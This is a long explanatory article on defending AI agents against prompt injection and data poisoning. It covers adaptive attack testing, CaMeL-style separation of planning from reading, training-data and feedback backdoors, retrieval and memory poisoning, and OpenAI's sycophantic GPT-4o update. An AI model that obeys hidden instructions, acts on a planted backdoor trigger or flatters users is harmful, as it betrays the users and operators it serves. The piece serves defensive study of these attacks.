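A fixed test measures the average success of prewritten attacks, whereas an attacker needs only the one that works best. The test texts are also public, so developers train models and detectors on them or similar ones. The standard AgentDojo attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Any defence added to that model would have shown an attack success rate of zero on the fixed test, including one that did nothing. An adaptive search, however, succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

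Later researchers have reduced the resources needed for adaptive testing. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve attacks over a small number of attempts, and told it only whether each attempt had worked. Five of the ten defences they tested had kept the fixed attack's success rate close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of those five. Against PIGuard, for example, the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. The exception was Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules instead of trying to recognise attacks.

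Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests were much riskier than precise ones. A hidden order in an email stands out if an employee has only asked the assistant to send a named customer a particular date. But a request to do whatever the email says covers the hidden order too.

By late 2026 the strongest models had become hard for people to attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks reused from Gray Swan's contest for human attackers succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then had teams of AI agents search for new attacks and share notes on what they had tried. These agents could reliably get even the most resistant models tested to follow instructions in a tool's output. More capable agents were more successful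 against every model.

The planted goals in this study were deliberately harmless. In one scenario, the goal was to trick an agent that was booking a tutoring session into recording someone's vital signs. Using harmless goals let the study test whether a model follows a stranger's orders separately from whether it can recognise a crime. The attacks would probably succeed less often if the goal were an obvious theft. The researchers argue, however, that harmless steps can add up to a harmful act. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they make a ransomware attack. The researchers also switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the study doesn't measure how safe Google's finished products are.

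### CaMeL: planning before reading

Another approach is to design the system so that untrusted text does less harm if it deceives the model. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

The split has a gap, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If the plan is to send a document to an address in some notes, an instruction hidden in those notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap.

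Suppose an employee at the wholesaler asks the assistant to answer the Grand Hotel's latest email with the delivery date of the order it mentions. The planner sees only this request and a list of the available tools. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
email  = latest_email(customer="Grand Hotel")
number = ask_reader("Find the order number", email)
order  = look_up_order(number)
send_email(to=address_on_file("Grand Hotel"), text=order.date)
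```

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches a label recording where the text came from and who may read it. The quarantined model, called `ask_reader` here, then looks for the order number. If the email contains a hidden instruction to collect the week's sales and send them to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return a value. The program has no step that collects sales, and the email cannot add one.

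The attacker can still make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The interpreter would then look up the wrong order, but that order's label allows only staff and the customer who placed it to read it. Before `send_email` runs, a rule written in ordinary code checks the recipient against the label and blocks the email.

Values also keep their labels through each step of the program. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the email instead of the customer database, the address would still be labelled untrusted, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows in a worked example. The rule for sending email could then block the message or require the employee's approval.

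*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar email agent mathematically. Without labels, the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. With labels, the interpreter treats any answer based on the notes as private and never sends it. A small leak remains if the attacker can see the details of refused requests, because they may depend on the notes, but showing only which tool the interpreter refused is harmless.

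### What CaMeL costs and where it stops

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to prevent succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a task that takes an undefended agent 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost about 17 cents with CaMeL instead of 6.

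That is a small drawback for an agent that handles customers' data, but the benchmark suits the design. Planning in advance only works when the request determines the steps. If the employee says "do what the customer asks", the steps are in the customer's email, so the agent can't plan them before reading it. Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were the most vulnerable to attack.

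Agents that operate a computer through its screen are also difficult to defend, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever might appear. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still make the agent follow the wrong branch, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Labels and rules help less here because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

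CaMeL treats the employee's own request as trusted, so it can't help if the employee pastes a stranger's text into that request. It also can't guarantee that an answer is true, because a deceived quarantined model can still return a false summary. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and a rule that lets any employee's assistant send any order to any address would make the labels useless.

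Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because most of their attacks couldn't change a plan written beforehand, and they added that such designs suit only some tasks. The omission is reasonable, but it leaves CaMeL's rules, labels and interpreter without a comparable test. Narisetty and colleagues complain of the same lack of testing for defences that enforce limits outside the model. In their own test of one such defence, Progent, it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. This evidence is encouraging but slight, because they used one small model and one handmade attack.

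### Simpler limits

Most companies could apply the same idea without building an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to ensure that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger a harmful action. Each makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
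|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misclassified |
| Dual model | The planner handles values from untrusted text without seeing them | Supply a false value |
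| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Plant text in the data that remains |

For an email and calendar assistant, the paper considers the second, fourth and fifth patterns in the table. Map-reduce would suit a narrower job, such as finding the invoices in an inbox. A hostile email could then be wrongly counted as an invoice, but the attacker could get the same result by sending a fake invoice.

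Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, it should have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule is similar to Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property is broader, so it also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments.

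The wholesaler's assistant has all three. Its owners could let it read mail only from known senders, which would rule out new customers. More practically, they could let it send messages only to addresses on file. That would stop a stranger from receiving the orders, but not an attacker who is already a customer. Meta itself warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail.

Reducing the assistant's privileges would close some of that gap. To answer a question about a delivery, it needs only the orders of the customer who asked, not the whole mailbox. The wholesaler's software can enforce this by limiting the assistant's access to what each task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential lets an agent into a company's system but doesn't settle which actions anyone has authorised. A general restriction such as a sandbox is less precise.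 *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email at all, a hijacked model can still leak data in a plausible message.

### Asking a person

Human approval is the easiest limit to add, but it works only if the person reads what they approve. Suppose the assistant drafts 200 replies a day and one incoming email in 10,000 is an attack. An employee who has to approve every reply would see an attack about once every 50 working days, and after thousands of harmless messages would probably be clicking "approve" out of habit.

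Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Approval can also fail when the agent does harm through a step that nobody thought would need it. Zenity's takeover of Claude in Chrome worked even in the mode that requests approval before acting.

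Asking the employee for approval less often should help. If the wholesaler's software required approval only for messages that went to a new address or contained another customer's data, the employee might see five requests a day and have time to check them. The software could use CaMeL's labels to identify these messages. It should also display the real recipient and attachments itself, because a hijacked model could describe them falsely.

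Widely used products already have some of these limits. OpenAI's dots need the user's confirmation for each payment, and Anthropic stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links it finds in fetched pages. Both restrictions work even if the model has been deceived, but neither separates planning from reading as CaMeL does. The results for CaMeL's full design come from benchmarks, which can't measure how many refusals and questions ordinary users would tolerate.

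### Better models or firmer limits

Some developers hope that further training will make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate, as banks tolerate some card fraud. The recent scores for Gemini and Claude support this hope. Training also keeps agents useful for open-ended tasks, which is why people want them, and it protects users who would never write a security rule. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that developers may have to keep running automated attacks on their own models to stay ahead of attackers.

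Many security engineers reject this as a basis for safety. Willison says that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the other 1%. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) calls CaMeL an apparently important advance and quotes a description of it as abandoning the "failed strategy" of having models police themselves. OpenAI has conceded part of the argument, saying in a statement quoted by Narisetty and colleagues that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

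Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on the damage an attack would do as well as its chance of success. Suppose the wholesaler receives 100 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the rate for a single attempt in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5. If the worst result is a silly reply that costs $50 to fix, the expected loss is $10 a year. If it is a leak of the customer database that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Better training lowers the success rate, and limits outside the model reduce the damage when an attack succeeds.

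Where the damage would be serious, limits on the assistant's permissions deserve more trust than the model's resistance to hidden instructions, because an attacker who gets better at finding attacks can raise their success rate but can't give the assistant a permission it doesn't have. For an assistant that only drafts replies for a person to send, a resistant model may be enough. An agent with broad access and an instruction to deal with whatever comes in is the hardest to protect. Its owner can't write the plan in advance or foresee every permission it will need, so much of its protection still depends on the model's judgement.

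## Poisoning what a model learns, retrieves or remembers

An instruction hidden in an email usually affects only the task during which an agent reads it. Poisoning lasts longer, because the attacker plants data that a model will later train on, retrieve or remember. Where the data ends up determines how long it keeps working and how many people it reaches.

| Where the data ends up | Who can plant it | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
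|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages the developers collect | Everyone who uses the model | Until the developers replace the model |
| User feedback | Anyone who can rate answers | Everyone who uses the next version | Until the developers retrain or return to an earlier version |
| Documents the model searches | Anyone who can publish or edit one | Everyone whose question brings up the document | Until somebody removes it |
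| An assistant's memory | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | Usually one user | Until somebody deletes the entry |

### Backdoors in training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, someone could publish web pages in which a made-up word is always followed by praise for one brand of oven. A model trained on enough of these pages may praise the oven whenever the word appears in its input and behave normally otherwise. Its developers would probably not notice, because they have no reason to use the word in their tests.

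Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 such documents could be enough (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so a poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this harmless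 behaviour because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to answer questions.

They measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A likely explanation is that larger models see more clean text but also learn more from each example, and the two effects roughly cancel.

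The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 documents is for making a model output gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to plant. The poisoned documents contain the output the attacker wants, in the same form as the test, and almost any random tokens count as a success. To steal a file, however, an agent has to produce a working command, in a chat format that may not appear in the poisoned pages. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they planted a different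 behaviour, switching from English to German, it slowly faded as the model trained on more clean text.

### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data.

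The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. With a trigger that could occur naturally on the target's own computer, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned ones on tests of general ability.

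In this experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a matching model at the full 0.1% rate. A reliable harmful action therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents. The exact number is uncertain, because Hu and colleagues tested lower rates only with this weaker trigger and trained one model at each. All three sizes of model also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number needed stays constant as training data grows.

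Later training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean training on people's preferences between answers then deactivated it. Similar preference training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor, possibly because the preference data dealt with harmful requests. It therefore directly corrected the first backdoor, which made the model answer such requests, but contained nothing about the command Hu and colleagues had planted.

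In all these studies, the researchers poisoned their own models, so the results don't show whether an outsider could get enough documents into a commercial model's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That would exceed the rate in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, but the estimate describes what is feasible, not an actual attack.

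### Ratings as a training signal

Developers also train models on user feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer can be one of the reward signals in reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Some training methods use such ratings directly. One of them, called KTO, tries to reduce the following loss for each rated answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

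$$L = 1-\sigma\left(f\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z\right]\right)$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The fraction compares the answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the original model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the strength of the training, and $z$ sets a baseline. With $\beta = 1$ and $z = 0$, the loss starts at 0.5. Whether or not the answer is true, doubling its probability lowers the loss to 0.33 if users liked it and raises the loss to 0.67 if they disliked it.

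Users can influence a model's answer through the prompt, even though they can't write the answer themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gave a thumbs-up whenever it chose the false one. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. In one test, the false statement described an imaginary animal as real. The model chose this falsehood on 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attackers had also included the question they wanted to influence.

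The questions had only two options, so a model that guessed would score 50%. The attack did more to make the model doubt that the animal was imaginary than to make it believe the animal was real. When the researchers simply asked what the animal was, the model went back to its original answer. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the planted kind of answer only 16% of the time. Another common training method, DPO, produced a multiple-choice effect of just 11%. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable, which seems to overstate the similarity.

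The attack was better at changing the model's behaviour than at planting facts. After the same 200 malicious ratings, the model used an insecure programming practice in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. It could already write such code, so training only had to make it do so more often.

Diluting the malicious ratings with honest ones gave little protection. With false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones still led the model to choose the falsehood 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. A coordinated group, or one person with many accounts, could easily supply 100 ratings. However, Hillel and colleagues could test only open models, and a commercial provider has far more ratings and may filter them.

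User ratings can influence a model's behaviour considerably even without an attack. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Nobody had coordinated the ratings, but people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. The users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage.

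### Being found and being believed

The wholesaler's assistant fetches documents to answer questions, and a planted document can affect its answers without any training. Many search systems turn the question and every stored text into lists of numbers (vectors), arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of the similarity between a question $q$ and a text $t$ is

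$$S(q,t)=\frac{q\cdot t}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If the question is at (3, 4), a text at (4, 3) scores 0.96, one at (0, 5) scores 0.8 and one at (5, 0) scores 0.6. A system that fetches the best two texts would pass the first two to the model. An attacker who plants a text close to (3, 4) would push out the one at (0, 5).

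The planted text must also lead the model to the false answer once the search has found it. A copy of the question would score very highly in the search but contain no answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave each text one part designed to match the question and another designed to support a false answer. With five such texts per question added to a database of about 2.7 million, the model gave the false answer to 97% of the targeted questions. The attacker could not see the database or query the search system.

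A large database gives little protection because the model reads only the few texts that the search ranks highest. If the search returns five texts and all five are planted, the millions of legitimate texts don't affect the answer. Attackers also don't need to plant separate texts for each question. *UniC-RAG* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% on about 2,000 questions with 100 planted texts in a database of millions.

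These experiments assume that the attacker can add texts to the database. That is easy if the database includes public web pages, but much harder if it holds only the wholesaler's order records. Zou and colleagues also used models that are now old, and a newer one might detect that a text contradicts what it learned in training. This would be harder with a question about a supplier's new delivery terms, which the training data is less likely to cover.

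### Websites written to steer chatbots

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* says the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming", argues that the network may be trying to get chatbots to repeat its claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

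A study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. On 22 April 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, though most of the answers that cited one did not endorse what the site claimed.

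The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had identified the claims as disinformation. Their own study's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, all asked in English on one day, so they give a rough idea of how often chatbots repeat propaganda.

All the citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions on which there was little reliable coverage. The researchers call this lack of coverage a "data void" and take the pattern as evidence against grooming, which they would expect to affect many kinds of question. This is a fair argument that the network had not broadly corrupted the models' training. It is less convincing for search, because a planted page is most likely to be retrieved when it has few competitors. Someone can also create and fill a data void by inventing an event and publishing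 the only pages about it. The researchers acknowledge that people may create data voids deliberately. The study's evidence that the effect was small is therefore stronger than its evidence about the cause.

### Memories that outlast the email

Many assistants save notes about their users, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and add the relevant ones to the context of later conversations. In some products the model saves a note by calling a tool, while in others a separate program selects what to save from the conversation.

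Suppose a stranger's email gets the wholesaler's assistant to save a note saying that the company always sends copies of its invoices to a certain address. The employee may delete the email that afternoon. A month later, when someone asks the assistant to send out the invoices, it retrieves the note and treats it as the company's own preference, though the context no longer contains anything the stranger wrote.

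For this to work, the assistant must save the note, retrieve it at the right time and act on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps using hostile text hidden in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions. In conversation tests covering all three steps, the attack succeeded 41% to 73.9% of the time, depending on the model.

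*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average across two agents. Agents that read and wrote their memories more freely were more vulnerable. The study attributes this vulnerability to agents retrieving entries without checking where they came from. Defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection, which is unsurprising because many of them inspect fetched text, and a saved memory no longer looks like fetched text.

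Companies already try to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose by 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. Most of the companies had put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, and one was a security vendor. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

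The assistant receives these prompts as the user's own request, so the instruction hierarchy and CaMeL offer little protection against them.

Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and warns that it could distort advice about investments or children's safety. Its evidence shows that companies are trying this, but not how often they succeed, because Microsoft gives no count of altered memories or changed recommendations. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

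### Checking sources and filtering

One defence is to record where each item came from and give less weight to sources that strangers can edit. This suits the wholesaler, whose assistant could give the order database priority over any web page about the same delivery. The assistant could also attach the sender's address to every memory and refuse to send invoices on the basis of a note that came from an email. Recording sources is less useful for training data, because developers collect much of it from anonymous websites. Even a reputable source such as Wikipedia contains text by people nobody has checked.

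Filters are designed to detect the poison itself. Hu and colleagues argue that a training filter must catch nearly everything, since a small number of documents can be enough. This may be too pessimistic when the attacker plants few documents. If someone plants 250 and a filter catches 90%, only 25 remain, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attacker would have to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. False alarms also do less harm here than in the search for copiers, where they can lose customers their accounts. A developer that wrongly discards one page in 1,000 loses only 0.1% of its text.

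Reaching 90% is difficult against poison that the filter has not seen before. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing. Checking examples one at a time can also give false reassurance. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples too few to create a backdoor by themselves could create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can't learn whether the behaviour belongs to the trigger or to the task. Adding clean examples without the trigger teaches the model to link the behaviour to the trigger.

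Search systems can filter the texts they retrieve before the model reads them. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses the fact that planted texts tend to overlap unusually closely with the question and the answer the attacker wants, whereas genuine texts cover a subject more broadly. An attacker who knows this can write more broadly, though the planted text might then rank lower in the search results. The filter might also mistake a short, genuine answer to a common question for a planted one.

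### Limiting any one source

A developer can cap how many pages it takes from one website or how many ratings it counts from one account. A search system can return no more than one text from each publisher, so five texts planted on one site would take up only one result. These limits work even if nobody has identified the poisoned data.

Such caps depend on knowing which sources are really separate. The Pravda network has about 150 sites, and one of the proxy networks that copiers used had more than 20,000 accounts. With a cap of one rating per account, Hillel and colleagues' attack would need 200 accounts, which would be hard for a prankster to manage but easy for the operator of such a network. Caps can also exclude useful documents when one source really is the best. If an employee asks how to install a certain oven, the five most useful documents may all come from its manufacturer.

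### Reviewing memories

Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Memories are usually short and written in plain language, so this is easy in principle, but the user still has to recognise a false one. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the software may summarise or rewrite what it saves, so an entry may not resemble the text that caused it. A false note that the company prefers a certain haulier could look normal to an employee who joined last month.

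Asking the user to approve each memory, with its source shown, would catch more. The software could ask only about memories that come from someone else's text or could affect payments, recipients or recommendations, so that users get few enough requests to read them. Products that use a separate program to save memories later would need some redesign, because the conversation may end before there is anything to approve.

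Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false memories saved, but did not work consistently across models or against adaptive attacks. An assistant that saved nothing from outside text would be better protected, but it would also lose useful information, such as a regular customer's request for deliveries before noon.

### Why weights are hard to clean

Deleting a planted document from a search database stops later searches from finding it. Deleting a false memory similarly stops the assistant from using it again, but the user may also have to find and delete any later notes the assistant based on it, and can't take back invoices the assistant has already sent.

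A developer can undo a bad update by returning to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI began to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users on 28 April, three days after its release, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. This was quick because the fault was obvious and the company still had the previous version. A backdoor affects the model's behaviour only when its trigger appears, so it may go unnoticed for months. If it entered during pretraining, every later version built on the same base model may contain it.

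Deleting poisoned documents from the training data does not change a model that has already been trained on them. Each document changed many of the model's weights by tiny amounts, and other documents changed the same weights before and afterwards, so there is no separate part containing the backdoor that a developer could remove. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the poisoned documents, which is very expensive and requires knowing which documents they were.

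Further training on clean data is cheaper, but its effectiveness has varied between experiments. It slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, deactivated their backdoor for harmful requests, and left Hu and colleagues' harmful command mostly in place. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also has no simple way to check whether the backdoor is gone, because a model with a working backdoor can give the same answers as a model without one on every ordinary test.

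Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they run and limiting its permissions, as one would against hidden instructions. These measures can stop a harmful command whether it came from an email or from the model's training. They protect much less against a poisoned recommendation, because an assistant that has learned to prefer one supplier needs no special permission to recommend it.

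## How these risks differ from software vulnerabilities

Nobody can delete a backdoor from a model's weights the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument about prompt injection. He warned security professionals not to treat it as another form of SQL injection, because they would expect a complete fix that may never exist.

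### Why SQL injection has a fix

SQL injection, in which a database treats text typed by a visitor as part of a command, is nearly 30 years old. David C sees the same confusion of data with instructions in other well-known flaws, such as cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a stranger submitted as text. Engineers fix these flaws by enforcing a separation between data and instructions.

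The usual fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The first two lines below use one to look up a customer's orders, and the last two give a similar job to a language model.

```
command = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
orders  = database.run(command, [name])

prompt  = "List the orders this customer mentions: " + email
orders  = model.run(prompt)
```

Software can send a database a command with a question mark in place of a customer's name, and send the name separately. The database works out what the command does before filling in the name, so the name can't change what it does. If a visitor enters a command to delete the table as their name, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. A language model processing an email, however, receives its instructions and the email as one sequence of tokens. Many APIs have separate fields for the two, but the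 software joins them before the model processes them.

David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whether the person asking has permission, but he thinks a language model will remain open to trickery. He says companies should therefore make attacks rarer and less damaging, and avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. After opening a stranger's email, the wholesaler's assistant then couldn't search the mailbox, because the stranger couldn't.

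Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* overstates David C's pessimism. It reports him as arguing that detection, training and the marking of untrusted text are "doomed to failure", but he includes marking among the ways to make attacks harder. His warnings are about filters that block known bad phrases and products that claim to stop attacks completely.

### From "no separation today" to "never"

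David C usually writes that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix, but at one point he says the risk can't be mitigated. The cautious claim is better supported, because he describes how current models work but doesn't prove that nobody could build one that keeps data and instructions apart. Computer memory also holds programs and data as the same kind of bytes, and engineers later found ways to separate them. One of his own examples is an ARM processor feature that tags memory and enforces such a boundary.

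A processor can enforce its tags because it can check them before each use of memory and block that use. A language model has no comparable step, since every token is supposed to influence the ones that follow. An assistant also has to understand the email and sometimes do what the sender asks, whereas a database can compare a customer's name with others without understanding it. Even perfect labels would show only who wrote each sentence, not which of the sender's requests the employee would approve.

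Whether "never" is right therefore depends on the task. If the employee's request sets the steps in advance, a system such as CaMeL can already enforce much of the separation outside the model. But separation can't solve the problem when the employee says "deal with whatever comes in", because the next step is then supposed to depend on the stranger's text.

Even a complete solution to prompt injection would take years to spread. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection only in the programs that use them, and for a long time most didn't. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring about better defaults. He expects a similar wave if companies add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

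### Finding and testing a fault

The table compares a typical flaw in a program with a weakness in a model's behaviour. There are exceptions on both sides.

| Question | Typical software flaw | Weakness in a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the fault? | In particular lines of code or a setting | Across many weights, and in how a product uses the model |
| Can others reproduce it? | Usually, with the same version and input | Often only as a success rate over many tries |
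| What is a fix? | A change that closes the route | Retraining, a filter or tighter permissions |
| How do developers verify the fix? | They inspect the code and repeat the attack | They repeat many attacks many times, and again after each update |
| What determines severity? | What the flaw lets an attacker do | The model's tools and data, and how often the attack works |
| Who is exposed? | Anyone running an affected version | Possibly every product built on the model |

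Programmers can completely fix some prompt injection flaws in code. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of flaw maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, gives an example in its entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A program takes the reference numbers of two CWE entries and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. After the second number, an attacker adds an order to write a pirate poem, and the chatbot obeys. The programmer can prevent this by accepting only inputs that consist of the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits.

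MITRE rates cleaning the input as a highly effective defence. That is true for reference numbers but misleading for the wholesaler's emails, because an attack in an email may contain only ordinary words.

Testing is also harder. A program usually does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, although some flaws appear only with rare timing. For language models, MITRE recommends running each test several times and testing again whenever the weights change. Several runs may be far too few. If an attack still works 1% of the time after a supposed fix, 100 tests have a 37% chance of missing it. A developer needs about 300 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for the same confidence that it is below 0.1%. Those tests don't cover other wordings of the attack that an attacker could try.

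### Patching and retraining

Retraining changes how likely a model is to do something. Suppose a model chooses between obeying a hidden order and ignoring it. If obeying scores two points lower, the model obeys about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1. If further training widens the gap to seven points, the rate falls to about 0.09%. No finite gap brings the rate to zero, and an unusual phrasing may narrow the gap again.

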